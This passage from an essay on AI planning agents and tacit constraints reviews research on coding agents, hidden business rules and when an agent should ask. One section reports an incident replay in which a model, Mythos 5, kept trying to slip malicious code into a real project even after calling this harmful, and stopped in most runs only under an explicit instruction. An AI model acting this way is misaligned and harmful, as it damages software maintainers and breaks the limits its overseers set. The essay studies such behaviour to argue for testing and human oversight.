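One of the problems was choosing what to pack in a bag of limited capacity. Under the added constraints, exactly one of the first two items had to be packed, and packing the third reduced the capacity by 2 kg. Neither constraint is hard to write as mathematics, but Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes left the new constraints out. They suspect the models were relying on textbook versions of the problems.

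Adding a constant can't change which plan is best, so the second test does not show that models cope well with a meaningfully different objective. The result on constraints is still worrying for frontline work, where local constraints often make a textbook plan unusable. A stronger solver would not have helped, because it would have found the best plan for the same incomplete model.

Programmers have tacit constraints too, and *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI coding agents deal with them. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1 per cent of tasks in specialised software projects. Giving it all the existing code that the correct solution relied on raised its success rate by only about a fifth, to roughly 23 per cent. Having the agent explore the project and summarise what it learned added very little more.

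In one task, the agent had to write a function that set up part of a search system. Its code ran without errors but failed every test. Other parts of the project relied on the function to register a component in a shared directory, but nothing in the project stated this. The agent never looked for such a rule and never mentioned in its written reasoning that anything might be missing.

In Jiang and colleagues' remedy, the agent practises by rewriting existing functions without seeing the originals. It compares what its versions do with what the originals do and writes notes on the differences. The system shows it the relevant notes whenever it works on related code, so the agent doesn't have to identify when it needs them. This method solved 16.7 per cent more tasks than the best alternative. A visit planner could practise in a similar way on the caseworker's past days, but those include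 mistakes and bad habits, so they usually provide a less clear standard than a program's tests.

Sometimes the missing knowledge is about what happens after an action. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated company computer system with more than 4,000 business rules. In one example, an employee who receives more than three pieces of equipment automatically drops one level of security clearance. Another rule then removes any equipment that requires the higher level. An agent that assigns her two more items gets a message each time that the assignment succeeded, and never learns that the system has undone some of its work.

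When Gupta and colleagues let agents see how their actions changed the database, success rose as much as sevenfold. Some failures that look like poor judgement may therefore occur because the agent cannot see what it did. But such records are slow and expensive to produce and often require special access, so many organisations could not supply them routinely.

### When an agent should ask

A capable planner can ask the caseworker instead of guessing, as a sensible new colleague would. Drossman and colleagues' simulated school planning showed how much a conversation can help. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not allow questions, reasoning that people often want an assistant to work without interrupting them, so their results can't show which agents would have asked, or whether they would have asked about the right things.

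The value of a question depends on how likely the planner thinks it is that something is wrong. Suppose it puts the chance that the interpreter can't manage both A and C at p. There are three things it can do:

| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Recommend A, C and D | 11 − 3p |
| Recommend A and B | 10 |
| Ask, then recommend the better plan | 11 − p − q |

The first line assumes that a caseworker who discovers the clash at C's door ends the day with 8 points, as before. In the last line, q is the number of points lost by interrupting her. If q is 0.2, the planner should ask whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.8. Below that range the risk is too small to justify a question, and above it the planner should avoid the pairing without asking.

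Better background knowledge makes p more accurate. If the planner has never considered the interpreter, p is effectively zero and it will not ask, even if asking would take little effort. Jiang and colleagues' coding agents seem to have been in this position. In such cases, builders can't rely on an instruction to "ask if unsure", but they could require the agent to present its plan before acting and to list what it has assumed about people, places and equipment. The caseworker might then notice the assumption that one interpreter can attend both visits, even if neither she nor the agent had thought to question it.

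An agent can also ask too many questions. If it sends her 30 a day, she may start approving plans without reading them, and the builder will then learn nothing from her approvals. A fair test of agents would count needless questions as well as necessary ones the agent didn't ask.

### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

A planner that works out it shouldn't do something might do it anyway. The UK AI Security Institute replayed, in simulation, an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the researchers added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person, the model more often called the attack harmful when asked separately but continued it just as often. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack cut the attacks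 from every run to 3 in 25.

An agent's answers to questions are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave during a long task. A builder could ask whether it is acceptable to visit a family at midnight, get the right answer, and still find midnight visits in the plan. The builder has to test the agent's plans, including on days when breaking the limit on visiting hours would raise the score.

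The replays also suggest that builders should state important limits even when a capable model could infer them. But a limit that holds in 22 of 25 runs is not what mathematical planners call a hard constraint. If a breach would be serious, the organisation needs to make it impossible, for example by giving the agent no access to the booking system at night.

### Comparing agents with routing and patrol software

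An AI agent most resembles earlier planners when it chooses among a known set of actions to raise a measurable score. It makes little difference to the health worker whether a conventional solver or a language model fills her week with calls. In both cases, people can discover the error by looking at a draft plan and objecting to it.

Adding a hard constraint to a solver gives stronger assurance than writing the same rule into a language model's instructions. If PAWS's model contains a 10 km limit, the solver will not return an 11 km route unless the software has a fault. A language model can describe the limit correctly and still return a route that exceeds it.

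Builders can get some of that assurance back by dividing the work. The language model reads the notes and proposes constraints, and a solver produces a plan that obeys them. The caseworker can read a constraint such as a + c ≤ 1 in plain words before the solver runs. The model can still lose a constraint when it translates the notes, as Chen and colleagues observed, and this approach suits only work that fits a mathematical model. Nobody can list in advance every action available to an agent that sends emails, edits software and searches the web.

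For the same reason, an agent with many possible actions can break limits that earlier builders never had to consider. ORION can put a customer in the wrong place on a route, but it can't email her, cancel her order or change the mileage records that UPS uses to evaluate ORION. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the objective depends on people still being able to change it or switch the planner off. Builders of a general agent have to protect that ability, which builders of route software could take for granted.

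The older software, however, could not detect an omission by itself. PAWS would have routed rangers through the lake every week until somebody changed the map. An agent that reads patrol reports might find the problem after one complaint, or before the first patrol. Studying only conventional planners would therefore lead us to overestimate how many obvious facts a modern agent will miss.

The rangers, drivers and caseworkers in these deployments carried out the plans themselves, so they could also correct them. When the route crossed water, the rangers walked round it, and the builders learned of the problem with little harm done. An agent that carries out its own plan removes that check, and may finish before anyone has seen the plan. An organisation can keep the check where it matters most by letting the agent make reversible changes on its own but requiring a practitioner's approval for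 anything hard to undo. Someone still has to decide which actions are hard to undo, and the caseworker may know of some that look harmless to everyone else.
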